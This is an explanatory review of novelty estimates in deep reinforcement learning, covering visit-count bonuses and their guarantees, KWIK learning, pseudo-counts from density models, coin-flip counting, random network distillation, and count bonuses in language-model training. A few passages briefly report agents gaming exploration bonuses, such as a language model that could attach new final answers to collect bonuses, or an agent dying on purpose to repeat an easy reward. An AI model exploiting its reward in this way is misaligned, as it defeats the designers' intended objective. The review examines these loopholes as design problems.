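# Heuristic novelty estimates in deep reinforcement learning and their missing guarantees

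## What a novelty estimate has to do, and what a guarantee would be

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the consequences of its own actions. At each time step the agent is in a state s, such as a position on a board or a camera image. It takes an action a, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a next state. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) defines the other standard terms. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A value function gives the expected total future reward from a state under a given policy, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ below 1 for every step of delay. The action value Q(s,a) is the same total when the agent begins with action a. If the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action,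 the problem is a Markov decision process. Deep reinforcement learning represents the policy or the values with neural networks, because a table with one row per possible camera image would be too large to store.

An agent of this kind is competent only in situations its experience covers, so it helps to measure how far that experience extends. A novelty estimate is a number the agent computes for this purpose, and it should be high where the agent has little relevant experience and low where it has much. In a small problem, the agent can count its visits, and theorems establish how far the designer can trust the count. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the count with other quantities, such as the error of an auxiliary network or the disagreement among several networks. These often work, but they mostly lack a proof comparable to the one for counts. How much that matters depends on what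 the agent does with the estimate.

### Exploration and caution

An exploration bonus adds the novelty estimate, suitably scaled, to the reward. This makes unfamiliar states look more rewarding, so the agent visits them. A caution penalty subtracts the estimate from the reward or the value, which keeps the agent near what it has already encountered. Caution is the natural choice in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try new actions.

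Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, took bonuses designed for exploration and flipped the sign. The flip needs some care. An agent trains its value estimate towards a value target, the observed reward plus the discounted estimated value of the next state. Suppose the designer subtracts the penalty b from the reward, so that the target becomes

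$$r - b(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Every pair (s,a) in this expression comes from the recorded data, where b is close to zero, so the subtraction does almost nothing. The danger sits in the last term, where the maximum runs over actions a′ that the data may never contain. Rezaeifar and colleagues therefore move the penalty there:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \bigl(Q(s',a') - b(s',a')\bigr).$$

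The two versions lead to the same policy if the values are exact for every state and action. They lead to different policies when a neural network estimates the values from a finite dataset, and only the second version keeps the agent from relying on estimates that the data don't support.

*Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper on learning from fixed data, notes that optimism and pessimism rest on very different reasoning, despite their nearly identical formulas. An optimistic agent can overrate an action because it will try the action and see the result. A pessimistic agent can't check its estimates this way during training, so it needs its adjusted value to stay below the true value.

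### Ignorance, chance, and the two errors

An observer tossing a coin of unknown bias is unsure of the probability of heads. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks with more tosses. The observer is also unsure how the next toss will land. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment and remains no matter how much data the observer collects. A novelty estimate should track only epistemic uncertainty. An estimate based on the agent's error in predicting single outcomes would track both kinds, because even the best possible forecast for a fair coin, one half, has an average squared error of 0.25 however many times the coin is tossed.

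A novelty estimate can make two kinds of error. A missed novelty is a situation rated as familiar even though the agent's predictions there are wrong. A false alarm is a situation rated as novel even though there is nothing left to learn in it.

If a novelty estimate misses something new, the exploring agent gets no bonus for pursuing it and may never collect the reward it leads to. That loss can be permanent, but the agent misses only extra reward and still earns what it earned before. Overestimating novelty tends to be a temporary error. As Rezaeifar and colleagues point out, an online agent that wrongly assigns a high value to an action will take it, experience the real return, and correct the value.

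A cautious agent has no such repair. Its network extrapolates values for actions that are not in the data, and some of those values are too high. The policy chooses actions with high estimated values, so it favors the ones that the network overestimates. The novelty penalty prevents this, but when the estimate misses a novel action, the penalty is absent where it is needed most. If the action cannot be undone, the agent may lose all future reward.

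Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make this precise by scoring an agent on the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. An agent that is safe with probability 0.999 in every round avoids catastrophe for 1,000 rounds with probability about 0.37, and for 5,000 rounds with probability below 0.01. They show that in general an algorithm which may consult a mentor either does so constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, they show that both the rate of questions and the regret (the shortfall against the mentor) can go to zero over time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the idea to agents that must also collect reward. These agents mostly follow a default algorithm and ask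 for help when the situation is unfamiliar, so the approach depends on their ability to recognise unfamiliar situations.

A false alarm can lead an exploring agent to spend all its time on a source of noise that never stops looking new. In a cautious agent, a false alarm means passing up a good option. This does matter, since an agent that avoids everything is useless, but it is usually survivable. Reusing an exploration estimate for caution therefore changes which error matters most, and good exploration scores are weak evidence that the estimate will work for caution.

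### Visit counts and a bonus with a proof

Let N(s,a) be the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent has seen n independent rewards for this pair. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, guarantees that with probability at least 1 − δ the true mean lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the observed average. This confidence interval shrinks as one over the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many visits.

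Such an interval supports both uses of novelty. For example, suppose an agent at a machine with two levers has pulled lever A 1,000 times, with an average payoff of 0.60, and lever B twice, with an average of 1.00. At δ = 0.05 the margin is about 0.04 for A and 0.96 for B. An explorer compares the upper ends of the intervals and pulls B, whose upper end is higher. A cautious agent compares the lower ends, 0.56 for A and 0.04 for B, and stays with A. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) proves a performance guarantee for the cautious rule in this simple setting. The proof assumes that the data contain the best lever with some minimum frequency, since a penalty cannot provide evidence about a lever that nobody pulled.

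Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, carried the explorer's rule over to problems with many states. Their algorithm MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus) keeps the average reward R̂ and the observed transition frequencies T̂ for each pair. It then solves

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat T(s'|s,a)\, \max_{a'} \tilde Q(s',a') + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}$$

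and takes the action with the highest value. Without the last term this would be ordinary planning in a learned model. The constant β comes from the same inequality as the confidence interval, and Strehl and Littman choose it large enough that, with high probability, the computed values never fall below the true optimal ones.

In outline, the proof treats a pair as known once the agent has tried it m times, where m is large enough to make the model accurate there. At any moment, the agent's current plan either stays among known pairs or has a noticeable chance of leaving them. If it stays, the model is accurate for the pairs it visits, and because the values were optimistic to begin with, the plan must be close to the best one. If it leaves, the agent visits an unknown pair, which can happen only a limited number of times before every pair is known, so the agent can't keep following poor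 plans indefinitely.

What comes out is a bound on the number of bad steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of optimal at all but a limited number of time steps, and that number is a polynomial in the number of states |S|, the number of actions |A|, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). Researchers call this property PAC-MDP, for "probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes". Up to logarithmic factors, the bound of Strehl and Littman is

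$$\frac{|S|^2 |A|}{\varepsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^6}.$$

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the expression comes to 40 trillion steps for 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, while the best lower bound known at the time gives 40,000. Part of the 40 trillion is slack in the analysis. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) later reported upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. People rarely run these algorithms with the constants that the theorems require. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) observes that the algorithms explore far too much with those constants, and that experimenters who tune them to get decent results lose the guarantee. Strehl and Littman found that their method performed better with m very large or infinite, a setting their proof does not cover.

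The promise is limited in three ways. First, it does not restrict when the bad steps occur. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, note that an agent could behave well for a long time and then badly again, for example on reaching a part of the world it had not seen. Second, it compares the agent with the best policy from its *current* state. Once a robot has driven down the stairs and broken its wheels, it may be doing as well as any robot in that position could, so its later steps do not count as mistakes. Third, it does not require the agent to know when it has learned enough. These terms are reasonable for an explorer, but the second leaves a cautious agent unprotected against the irreversible damage it is meant to avoid.

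Kolter and Ng also proved that a bonus can shrink too fast. If it shrinks faster than 1/√N, where N is the count, then some problem exists in which the agent, with probability above 0.15, stays short of optimal by a fixed amount for an unlimited number of steps. Their example has two levers, one with a fixed, known payoff and one with a random payoff that is slightly better on average. A few unlucky pulls can make the random lever look worse. After 100 pulls, a bonus of 1/N is down to 0.01 while the typical sampling error is still several times larger, so the bonus can be too small to correct the mistake and the agent can settle on the fixed lever for good. A guarantee for any substitute for counts therefore depends on how fast the estimate falls, as well as on its being high for new things and low for old ones.

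### Learners that may answer "I don't know"

A cautious agent needs a guarantee about each prediction, which PAC-MDP does not provide. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a form of learning, called KWIK, that provides one.

The learner starts with a hypothesis class, a set of candidates for the true function. On each input it either gives an answer or outputs "I don't know". A run fails if any answer is more than ε from the correct value, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. After each "I don't know", the learner observes the outcome, possibly with noise. The number of times it outputs "I don't know" must stay below a fixed bound that depends on ε, δ and the hypothesis class, which rules out a learner that never answers.

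In KWIK learning, an adversary may choose the inputs. This suits reinforcement learning, where the agent's changing behaviour determines what it meets next, so the inputs have no fixed distribution. But a KWIK learner may have to refuse to predict very often. Li and colleagues give the example of learning which of n yes-or-no conditions must all hold for a positive answer. A learner that can guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2 to the power n/2 refusals. For n = 40, that is 41 mistakes compared with about a million refusals.

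The coin makes the simplest worked case. The learner must report the probability of heads to within ε, and each refusal buys it one toss. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of tosses it needs before it may answer:

$$T \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the right-hand side is 184.4, so the learner declines 185 times and always answers after that. Increasing confidence by lowering δ to 0.01 raises the figure only to 265, whereas increasing precision by lowering ε to 0.01, with δ still at 0.05, raises it to 18,445. More tosses help because the learner is estimating the coin's bias, not predicting individual tosses.

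A Markov decision process with a finite number of states can be treated as a collection of coins, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Li and colleagues show that a learner can run the coin procedure on each coin separately, dividing δ among them, and that efficient algorithms based on visit counts in effect do this. With 100 states and 4 actions there are 40,000 coins, and the number of observations required for each rises from 185 to 715.

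All of this assumes that the truth lies in the learner's hypothesis class. In another example from Li and colleagues, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. With 10 patrons, there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. The learner keeps every pair that fits the evidence so far, answers when they all agree, and otherwise declines. Each refusal eliminates at least one pair, so the learner declines at most 89 times.

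Now suppose Ann and Ben are both instigators, which the class does not allow. When Ann comes in alone, the hypotheses disagree, so the learner declines to predict and then sees a fight. It keeps only the hypotheses in which Ann is the instigator. When Ben comes in alone, all of these predict peace. The learner answers "no fight" and is wrong, and it does not find out because it observes outcomes only after a refusal. A better algorithm of the same kind would not avoid this problem, because the KWIK definition requires the bound on refusals to hold even when the truth lies outside the class, and drops only the accuracy requirement. A learner that meets the definition must eventually stop declining, whether or not it can know the answer.

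Li and colleagues left open the case where the true function is outside the hypothesis class. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) doesn't assume that the function is in the class, but its guarantee is weaker. It bounds regret, the difference between the learner's total loss and that of the best available rule, and doesn't guarantee that any single answer is accurate.

### Where counting stops working

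Counts have a hypothesis class too. They treat two visits as experience of the same thing only if the states are identical, and they treat all other states as unrelated. This is harmless in a problem with 100 states. But a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels already has about 10^30 possible states, and an agent with a camera will almost never see the same one twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* that the count is then almost always zero and doesn't measure how novel a state is. An exploration bonus based on it is equally large everywhere and gives the agent no direction, while a caution penalty forbids every action.

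The agent needs a novelty estimate that generalises, so that a corridor it has walked down a hundred times counts as familiar even when the light has changed. Guarantees can still be proved for models that are linear in known features. For more general models, Bellemare and colleagues derived a substitute for the visit count from a density model, and others used prediction errors, ensembles and approximate Bayesian inference. All of these methods depend on which situations are treated as similar, and with a neural network, usually nobody has specified this. A low novelty estimate may therefore reflect real experience, or only a resemblance that is irrelevant to the task. A theorem about the method may concern an idealised version that nobody runs. Before using such an estimate, a practitioner therefore needs to know what it measures, what has been proved about it, and under which assumptions.

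## Estimating visit counts with a density model

A density model assigns a probability to every possible state, based on the states in its training data. It generalises to similar states, so after training on many images of a corridor, it also gives a higher probability to an image of the same corridor in slightly different light. Bellemare and colleagues use these probabilities to compute a pseudo-count, which can replace the true visit count in an exploration bonus such as the one in MBIE-EB.

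### From two probabilities to a count

Bellemare and colleagues estimate a state's visit count from how much the model's probability for that state rises after one more observation of it. Multiplying the probability by the number of steps so far works for a table, where a state's probability is its count N divided by the number of steps n. It fails for images because even a good model gives each possible picture a tiny probability, so the product is close to zero for familiar and unfamiliar pictures alike.

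Let ρ be the model's probability for the current state, and ρ′ its probability for the same state after the model has trained on it once more. Suppose both numbers came from a table that recorded N̂ visits to this state out of a total of n̂. One more visit would add one to each, so

$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}.$$

These are two equations in two unknowns. The first gives N̂ = ρn̂, and substituting this into the second gives

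$$\hat n = \frac{1-\rho'}{\rho'-\rho}, \qquad \hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

At each step the agent computes ρ for its current state, trains the density model on that state once, computes ρ′, and solves for the pseudo-count N̂. It then adds a bonus to the reward, which Bellemare and colleagues set to β/√(N̂ + 0.01) with β = 0.05. The 0.01 keeps the bonus finite when N̂ is zero.

Suppose a state has probability 0.02. The result depends on where one update takes it:

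| ρ′ after the update | Total n̂ | Pseudo-count N̂ | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 32 | 0.63 | 0.062 |
| 0.0297 | 100 | 2 | 0.035 |
| 0.0201 | 9,799 | 196 | 0.0036 |

The middle row matches a table of visit counts with 2 visits in 100 steps, since one more visit would raise the probability to 3/101, or about 0.0297. All the rows start from the same probability and differ only in how much a single observation changes it. When ρ′ is small, as it is for images, the pseudo-count depends almost entirely on the relative rise in probability. An update that doubles the probability gives a count of about 1, and one that raises it by one percent gives about 100.

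A small rise can mean either that the model has a lot of data on the state or that it learns slowly, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose a simple model moves its probabilities a fraction α of the way towards each new observation, so that ρ′ = ρ + α(1 − ρ). The total is then n̂ = (1 − α)/α, which depends only on the step size α. If α is 1/(n + 1), the total equals n and the counts are right. If α stays at 0.001, the total stays at 999. A state that makes up one percent of the agent's experience then has a pseudo-count of about 10 after a thousand steps and still about 10 after a billion, so its bonus never fades.

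The formula also fails if training on a state doesn't raise its probability. If the probability stays the same, the count is infinite and the bonus is zero, and if it falls, the count is negative and the bonus is undefined. Bellemare and colleagues call a model learning-positive if training on a state never lowers that state's probability. A table has this property. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) works through a table with four possible observations, each starting with one imaginary occurrence, and finds that the pseudo-count is exactly N + 1. Even with this table, the total bonus grows without limit under every policy as the run gets longer, although the average bonus per step goes to zero.

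### What the theorems cover

Bellemare and colleagues proved two theorems about pseudo-counts. Theorem 1 relates them to an older idea, that an agent should seek observations from which it learns a lot. Imagine a mixture of many candidate density models, each with a weight that Bayes' rule adjusts after every observation. The information gain IG is the distance (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) by which one observation shifts these weights. It is often impractical to compute, but the prediction gain, PG = log ρ′ − log ρ, is easy. If every candidate is learning-positive, then

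$$\mathrm{IG} \le \mathrm{PG} \le \frac{1}{\hat N} \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{PG} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat N}}.$$

A bonus of 1/√N̂ is therefore at least as large as the information gain. The bound of 1/N̂ matters because Kolter and Ng proved that a bonus that shrinks too fast cannot have a PAC-MDP guarantee. In the tabular case, a bonus proportional to information gain or prediction gain shrinks at least as fast as 1/N, which is too fast, while 1/√N is slow enough.

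This is a good argument for the square root, but it doesn't show that N̂ measures experience, because the information gain, the prediction gain and the pseudo-count all come from the same model. If the model stops learning too early, its prediction gain is zero and its pseudo-count is infinite, but the inequalities still hold.

Theorem 2 compares the pseudo-count with the true count in the limit of infinitely many steps. Let μₙ be the fraction of the first n steps that the agent spent in the state. The theorem assumes that μₙ settles to a limit μ, and it makes two assumptions about the model. The ratio of the model's probability to the true frequency must converge to some number r. And the ratio of their changes after one more visit, (ρ′ − ρ)/(μ′ − μ), must converge to some positive number ṙ. Then

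$$\frac{\hat N}{N} \;\to\; \frac{r}{\dot r}\cdot\frac{1-\mu r}{1-\mu}.$$

If the model matches the frequencies and changes at the same rate as they do, then r = ṙ = 1 and the ratio of the pseudo-count to the true count approaches 1. If r = 1 but the model changes twice as much with each observation, the pseudo-count approaches half the true count. A constant factor like this would do little harm, since the designer can adjust β to compensate. But r and ṙ can vary from state to state, so a less visited state can have a higher pseudo-count than a more visited one.

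The assumption about rates is easy to violate. Bellemare and colleagues give an example in which the simple model above uses a step size of n^(−2/3) instead of 1/n. Its probabilities still converge to the true frequencies, so it is a good density model by the usual standard, but ṙ is infinite. After a million steps the step size is 0.0001 and the total n̂ is about 10,000, so a state with 10,000 true visits has a pseudo-count of about 100. The ratio of pseudo-count to true count keeps falling as the run continues. Here the error makes the agent explore too much, because the bonus shrinks more slowly than it should.

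For tables with a fixed amount of imaginary prior experience, the ratio converges to 1 for every state that keeps a positive share of the visits. Existing guarantees for counts carry over best in this setting. But the result excludes states visited more and more rarely, for which the agent particularly needs a novelty estimate. The theorem also assumes a fixed sequence with stable visit frequencies, while a learning agent keeps changing where it goes.

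With a deep density model, the agent can still compute the formula as long as the network outputs proper probabilities. However, the proofs don't apply, because a network trained by gradient descent is not a mixture whose weights follow Bayes' rule, it may not be learning-positive, and its step size usually doesn't fall as 1/n.

### Freeway and Montezuma's Revenge

Bellemare and colleagues tested the method on Atari games with context tree switching (CTS), a fairly simple density model that predicts each pixel from its neighbours. They showed that models of this type can satisfy the assumptions of Theorem 2, with a limiting ratio that need not be 1.

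In Freeway the player guides a chicken across a road. The experimenters made the chicken wait for 250,000 frames, walk upwards for 250,000, and then repeat both phases. They tracked pseudo-counts for the starting position and for reaching the top of the screen. The pseudo-count for the top was almost zero when the chicken first arrived, then grew roughly in line with the number of real visits, although the cars were in different places each time. It also rose a little during the second waiting phase, when the chicken never reached the top, because the screen looks partly the same whether the chicken is at the start or the top.

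By the end, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times, a ratio of 109 to 1. Both pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these numbers, and their ratio was different. So the method ranked the two situations correctly and showed the right trend, but its output was not the kind of count that Hoeffding's inequality requires.

With the pseudo-count bonus, an agent learned within 50 million frames to get through 15 of the 24 trap-filled rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a game with so few rewards that most earlier agents scored close to zero. Part of the improvement came from a change to the learning rule, which mixed the usual value target with the total reward observed over the rest of the episode. This mixing carries the effect of a rare reward or bonus back to earlier states much faster.

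The density model also learned much faster than the value network, a problem that better counts alone would not solve. A state can therefore have a high pseudo-count, and almost no bonus, while the agent's value estimate there is still poor, so the bonus misses novelty even if the count is correct.

### Replacing the density model with a neural network

In *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) replaced CTS with PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts each pixel of an image from the pixels before it. They used a small version, with 2 blocks of layers instead of the standard 15, because the agent has to evaluate the model twice and update it once at every step.

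The theory asks for training on each state exactly once, in the order in which the agent meets them. Neural networks usually do better with random batches from a varied dataset, but Ostrovski and colleagues found that with some tuning they could train PixelCNN in the required order. The step size was harder to reconcile. Pseudo-counts grow in line with real counts only if the prediction gain falls as 1/n, whereas the network trained best with a constant learning rate of 0.001. They kept the constant rate and multiplied the prediction gain by a factor that shrinks over time:

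$$\hat N = \Bigl(\exp\bigl(0.1\, n^{-1/2}\,\max(\mathrm{PG},0)\bigr) - 1\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

They chose the power −1/2, and not the −1 of the theory, because it gave the best exploration in hard games.

In this formula, n is the number of steps in the whole run, not the number of visits to the state. Suppose a new kind of image appears and produces a prediction gain of 5. Its pseudo-count is about 200 if it first appears at step 10,000, and about 2,000 if it first appears at step 1,000,000. A table would give it the same count both times. The shrinking factor stops the agent from exploring forever, but it also makes late discoveries look familiar.

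The maximum in the formula handles updates that lower the state's probability, which happen when the optimiser overshoots. Setting the gain to zero avoids a negative count but makes the count infinite, so the agent gets no bonus for that visit, however new the state is.

An agent with PixelCNN bonuses reached a higher best score than one with CTS bonuses in 52 of 57 Atari games. Ostrovski and colleagues also found that much of the performance in the games with the rarest rewards, including Montezuma's Revenge, came from the mixed learning rule. Neither finding shows that the counts were accurate. Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the accuracy of the counts directly in a 42 by 42 grid world, where the agent saw only images and the experimenters kept the true counts. After 100,000 steps, PixelCNN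 gave the same bonus to states visited once and states visited 25 times, although true counts would make the bonus five times as large for states visited once.

### Counting features

A pixel model may treat two screens as different because of details irrelevant to the task. Martin, Narayanan S. and colleagues (2017), in *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore count in the same features the agent uses to estimate values, reasoning that the designer chose these features for their relevance. Their density model estimates a separate frequency for each feature and multiplies these estimates together. For example, after three observations of the feature vector (0,1,0), the unseen vector (1,1,0) has probability 0.1, while (1,0,1) has probability 0.002 because it differs from the observed vector in every feature.

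For binary features, they prove an upper bound on a simpler count, the number of steps times the state's probability. The bound is the sum of the state's similarities to all past states, where similarity is the fraction of features in common. A state that resembles nothing in the history therefore can't have a high count of this kind. But the bound is loose for states that partly resemble many others. For example, it allows a count of up to 500,000 for a state that shares half of its features with each of a million past states. The proof doesn't cover the pseudo-count that their agent uses, though they expect a similar result to hold.

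Multiplying separate frequencies also hides new combinations of familiar features. Suppose an agent has seen a room 50 times with the lamp on and the door open, and 50 times with the lamp off and the door closed. It has never seen the room with the lamp on and the door closed. Each feature has a frequency of one half, so the estimator of Martin and colleagues gives this new combination the same probability (0.25) and pseudo-count (about 38) as the two seen 50 times each. If the new combination is dangerous, a caution penalty based on this count will not prevent the agent from entering it.

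In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with simple linear value estimates used the method to visit as many as 14 rooms and averaged 2,745 points, compared with 400 for the same agent exploring at random. In Freeway, it scored zero with the same β, while the random explorer scored 30. The agent stood still and collected bonuses for new arrangements of traffic. Lowering β from 0.05 to 0.035 put it ahead of the random explorer. The features were good enough for estimating values, but many were irrelevant to the best policy, and the count treated them all alike.

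### When a model treats states as a group

In *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction*, Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare (2018) study how this kind of generalisation affects the guarantees. They first consider an agent that deliberately groups similar states and counts visits to each group. It can explore much faster because the bound on its number of bad steps depends on the number of groups rather than the number of states. However, it may never find the best policy if the states in a group differ in ways that matter.

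The analysis next uses a density model to supply the group counts. Suppose the model's probabilities, and their changes after each update, always stay within constant factors of the true ones. Then the pseudo-count stays within constant factors of the true count at every step, not just in the limit. The agent wastes time if the pseudo-count is too low, because the bonus is then too large, while a pseudo-count that is too high makes the bonus too small and lowers the probability that the guarantee holds. The designer can compensate for a bonus that is too small by raising β. For example, if the pseudo-count always lies between one eighth and eight times the true count, multiplying β by √8 restores the guarantee, but the bound on the number of bad steps may grow by a factor of up to 64. This correction requires knowing the constants, which are rarely known for a neural network.

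In practice, designers apply the formula to individual states and leave the grouping implicit in the density model, which creates a separate error. If the model divides a group's probability evenly among its members, a visit to one member raises the probability of each by a small amount, and the formula turns a small rise into a high count. For example, if a group of 100 states received 900 of an agent's 1,000 steps, each member has a pseudo-count of about 8,900, even if the agent has never visited it. That is almost nine times the total number of steps. If the group received only 100 of the 1,000 steps, the pseudo-count is a more reasonable 111. The inflation becomes severe when the agent spends most of its time in one group, as a cautious agent tends to do.

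Ali Taïga and colleagues built a small problem in which this inflation is harmful. One action always gives a reward of 0.001, and the other gives 100 with probability one in 10,000, so its average reward is ten times higher. The bonus has to stay large until the agent sees the rare reward, but an inflated count can end exploration too soon. They also derived a corrected pseudo-count that equals the count of the group when its members are exactly alike, but it requires a second update of the density model at each step.

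The correction doesn't help if the groups are wrong for the task. In a test with nine connected rooms, the density model treated all positions in a room as one group. The bonus attracted the agent to new rooms but didn't help it cross a room to the next door. Without enough random movement, the agent failed completely, while an agent with true counts mostly did well. Correcting the counts made no noticeable difference.

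### Counting with coin flips

Lobel and colleagues estimate visit counts without a density model. Each time the agent visits a state, their method flips a fair coin and stores the result, +1 or −1, with the state. A network then learns to predict the flips from the state. Because fair coin flips are unpredictable, the output that minimizes squared error is the average of all flips stored for that state.

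The expected square of this average after n visits is 1/n. After one visit, the average is +1 or −1, so its square is 1. After three visits, it is ±1 with probability 1/4 and ±1/3 with probability 3/4, so the expected square is 1/4 + (3/4)(1/9) = 1/3. Multiplying the square root of the expected square by the constant β gives the MBIE-EB bonus.

A single coin gives a very noisy estimate. For a state with many visits, the standard deviation of the square is about 1.4 times the value it estimates. The method therefore flips d coins per visit and averages the squares, which reduces the relative error to roughly 32 percent for 20 coins and 10 percent for 200. The network doesn't have to output probabilities, and it can train on random batches and reuse the same data. If it is flexible enough and training converges, it recovers the true counts for the states in its data, regardless of how fast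 it learns.

Lobel and colleagues report that the trained network's output tends towards zero for states very unlike those in training. A bonus near zero normally means a huge number of visits, so the most unfamiliar states would look the most familiar. To correct this, they add the output of a second network with fixed random weights, scaled so that its average square is 1 over the states seen so far. If the trained network outputs zero for a new state, the total then corresponds to about one visit. This design is sensible, but it does not guarantee that result, because the scaling uses only states the agent has already met and the trained network may not output zero for new ones.

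In the image-based grid world, the coin-flip bonus followed the true counts closely. An agent using it earned more reward than one using PixelCNN. It earned about the same as an agent using random network distillation (RND), which measures a network's error in copying another network, even though RND's bonus tracked the counts much less closely. When Lobel and colleagues made the outcomes of actions more random, the coin-flip agent had a clearer advantage over RND. In the standard version of Montezuma's Revenge, all the exploration bonuses they tried did about equally well. Accurate counts seem to matter most when chance plays a large part, which fits the theory, since the inverse square root accounts for sampling noise.

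### Recent uses, and counts for language models

Some recent work leaves out the network too. *SUN* (2026), a method for agents that set their own goals, stores past states in a buffer and counts how many lie within a fixed radius of each one. The designer must choose the features and the radius, so the similarity rule is at least explicit.

Most of the new interest comes from training language models by reinforcement learning, where a state may be a question together with a partial or complete answer. Long texts rarely repeat exactly, so exact counts are again of little use. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a coin-flip network to the internal representation of a prompt and its response, and rewards responses with low estimated counts. The paper proves that, if the reward is a linear function of known features,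 an optimistic rule has a total shortfall that grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The optimistic term becomes a count bonus only if each prompt-response pair has its own feature, as in a table. The algorithm's coin-flip network meets neither condition exactly, so the theorem motivates the algorithm but does not apply to it.

Their experiments used two fairly small models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a model's answers beat reference answers after adjusting for length, the bonus raised the best result from 22.2 to 27.2 percent for Zephyr and from 33.9 to 35.5 percent for Llama. In the last round, Zephyr's answers became longer and its adjusted score fell slightly to 26.9 percent. Bai and colleagues suspect the bonus encouraged longer answers, since lengthening an answer is an easy way to make it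 different from earlier ones.

*Count Counts* (2025) uses counts from a coin-flip network to reward unusual lines of reasoning. It avoids density models because they need normalised probabilities and make batching difficult. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses the same kind of network to guide a tree search over reasoning steps. Both rely on the language model's internal representations to distinguish different ideas, which the representations can fail to do. *CDE* (2025) tried a cruder method, sorting numerical summaries of reasoning traces into cells and counting the traces in each. Different patterns of reasoning ended up in neighbouring cells, and the bonus did not produce useful exploration. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) considers counts unsuited to such large spaces and instead uses elliptical bonuses, which measure how well past data cover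 a direction in the representation. These bonuses have strong guarantees when the problem is linear.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) goes back to true counts by counting final answers. A mathematics problem can have endlessly many written solutions, but the model proposes only a limited number of different final answers. The method adds a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question. A model could collect this bonus by attaching a new answer to the same reasoning. To prevent this, the training update excludes the words of the final answer and changes only the reasoning before it.

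## Measuring the error in copying a random network

Random network distillation (RND) estimates novelty without a density model or a count. The agent has two neural networks. The target has random weights that never change, and the predictor learns to reproduce the target's output on the observations the agent meets. The predictor should be accurate for familiar observations and inaccurate for unfamiliar ones, so its error serves as the novelty estimate. Burda, Edwards and colleagues introduced the method in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) because they wanted a bonus that requires little computation even when an agent plays many copies of a game at once. A pseudo-count requires a model update at every step, whereas RND handles a whole batch of observations in one pass.

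### The procedure

Let f be the random target and f̂ the predictor. Both turn an observation x into a list of numbers, and the bonus is the squared distance between the two lists:

$$b(x) = \lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2.$$

In the Atari experiments, the program runs as follows:

1. An agent acting at random plays for a short time while the program records the mean and standard deviation of each pixel. From then on, the program subtracts the running mean from each pixel, divides by the running standard deviation, and clips the result to between −5 and 5 before passing it to the two networks.
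2. The learning agent plays 128 steps in each of 128 copies of the game, and the program computes b for every new observation.
3. The program divides the bonuses by a running estimate of the standard deviation of their discounted sum, which keeps them on a similar scale across games and throughout training.
4. Two outputs of the value network, called value heads, separately estimate the future game reward and the future bonus. The sum of the two estimates is the agent's value function.
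5. The policy trains on the whole batch and the predictor on a random quarter of it. The program then returns to step 2.

Normalising the observations matters because the random target can't adapt to an awkward input scale, as the trainable network can. Without normalisation, the target's output may barely vary from one observation to the next. Clipping makes the estimate less useful for deciding when to be cautious, because both networks receive the same input whether a sensor reads 6 or 600 standard deviations above the mean.

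The two value heads let the designer treat game rewards and bonuses differently. Burda and colleagues sum game rewards only until "game over" but keep summing bonuses into the next game. If the bonuses also stopped there, the agent would avoid any risky manoeuvre that might lead to a secret room, because it would lose all future bonuses if it failed. If the game rewards continued, the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose, and repeat.

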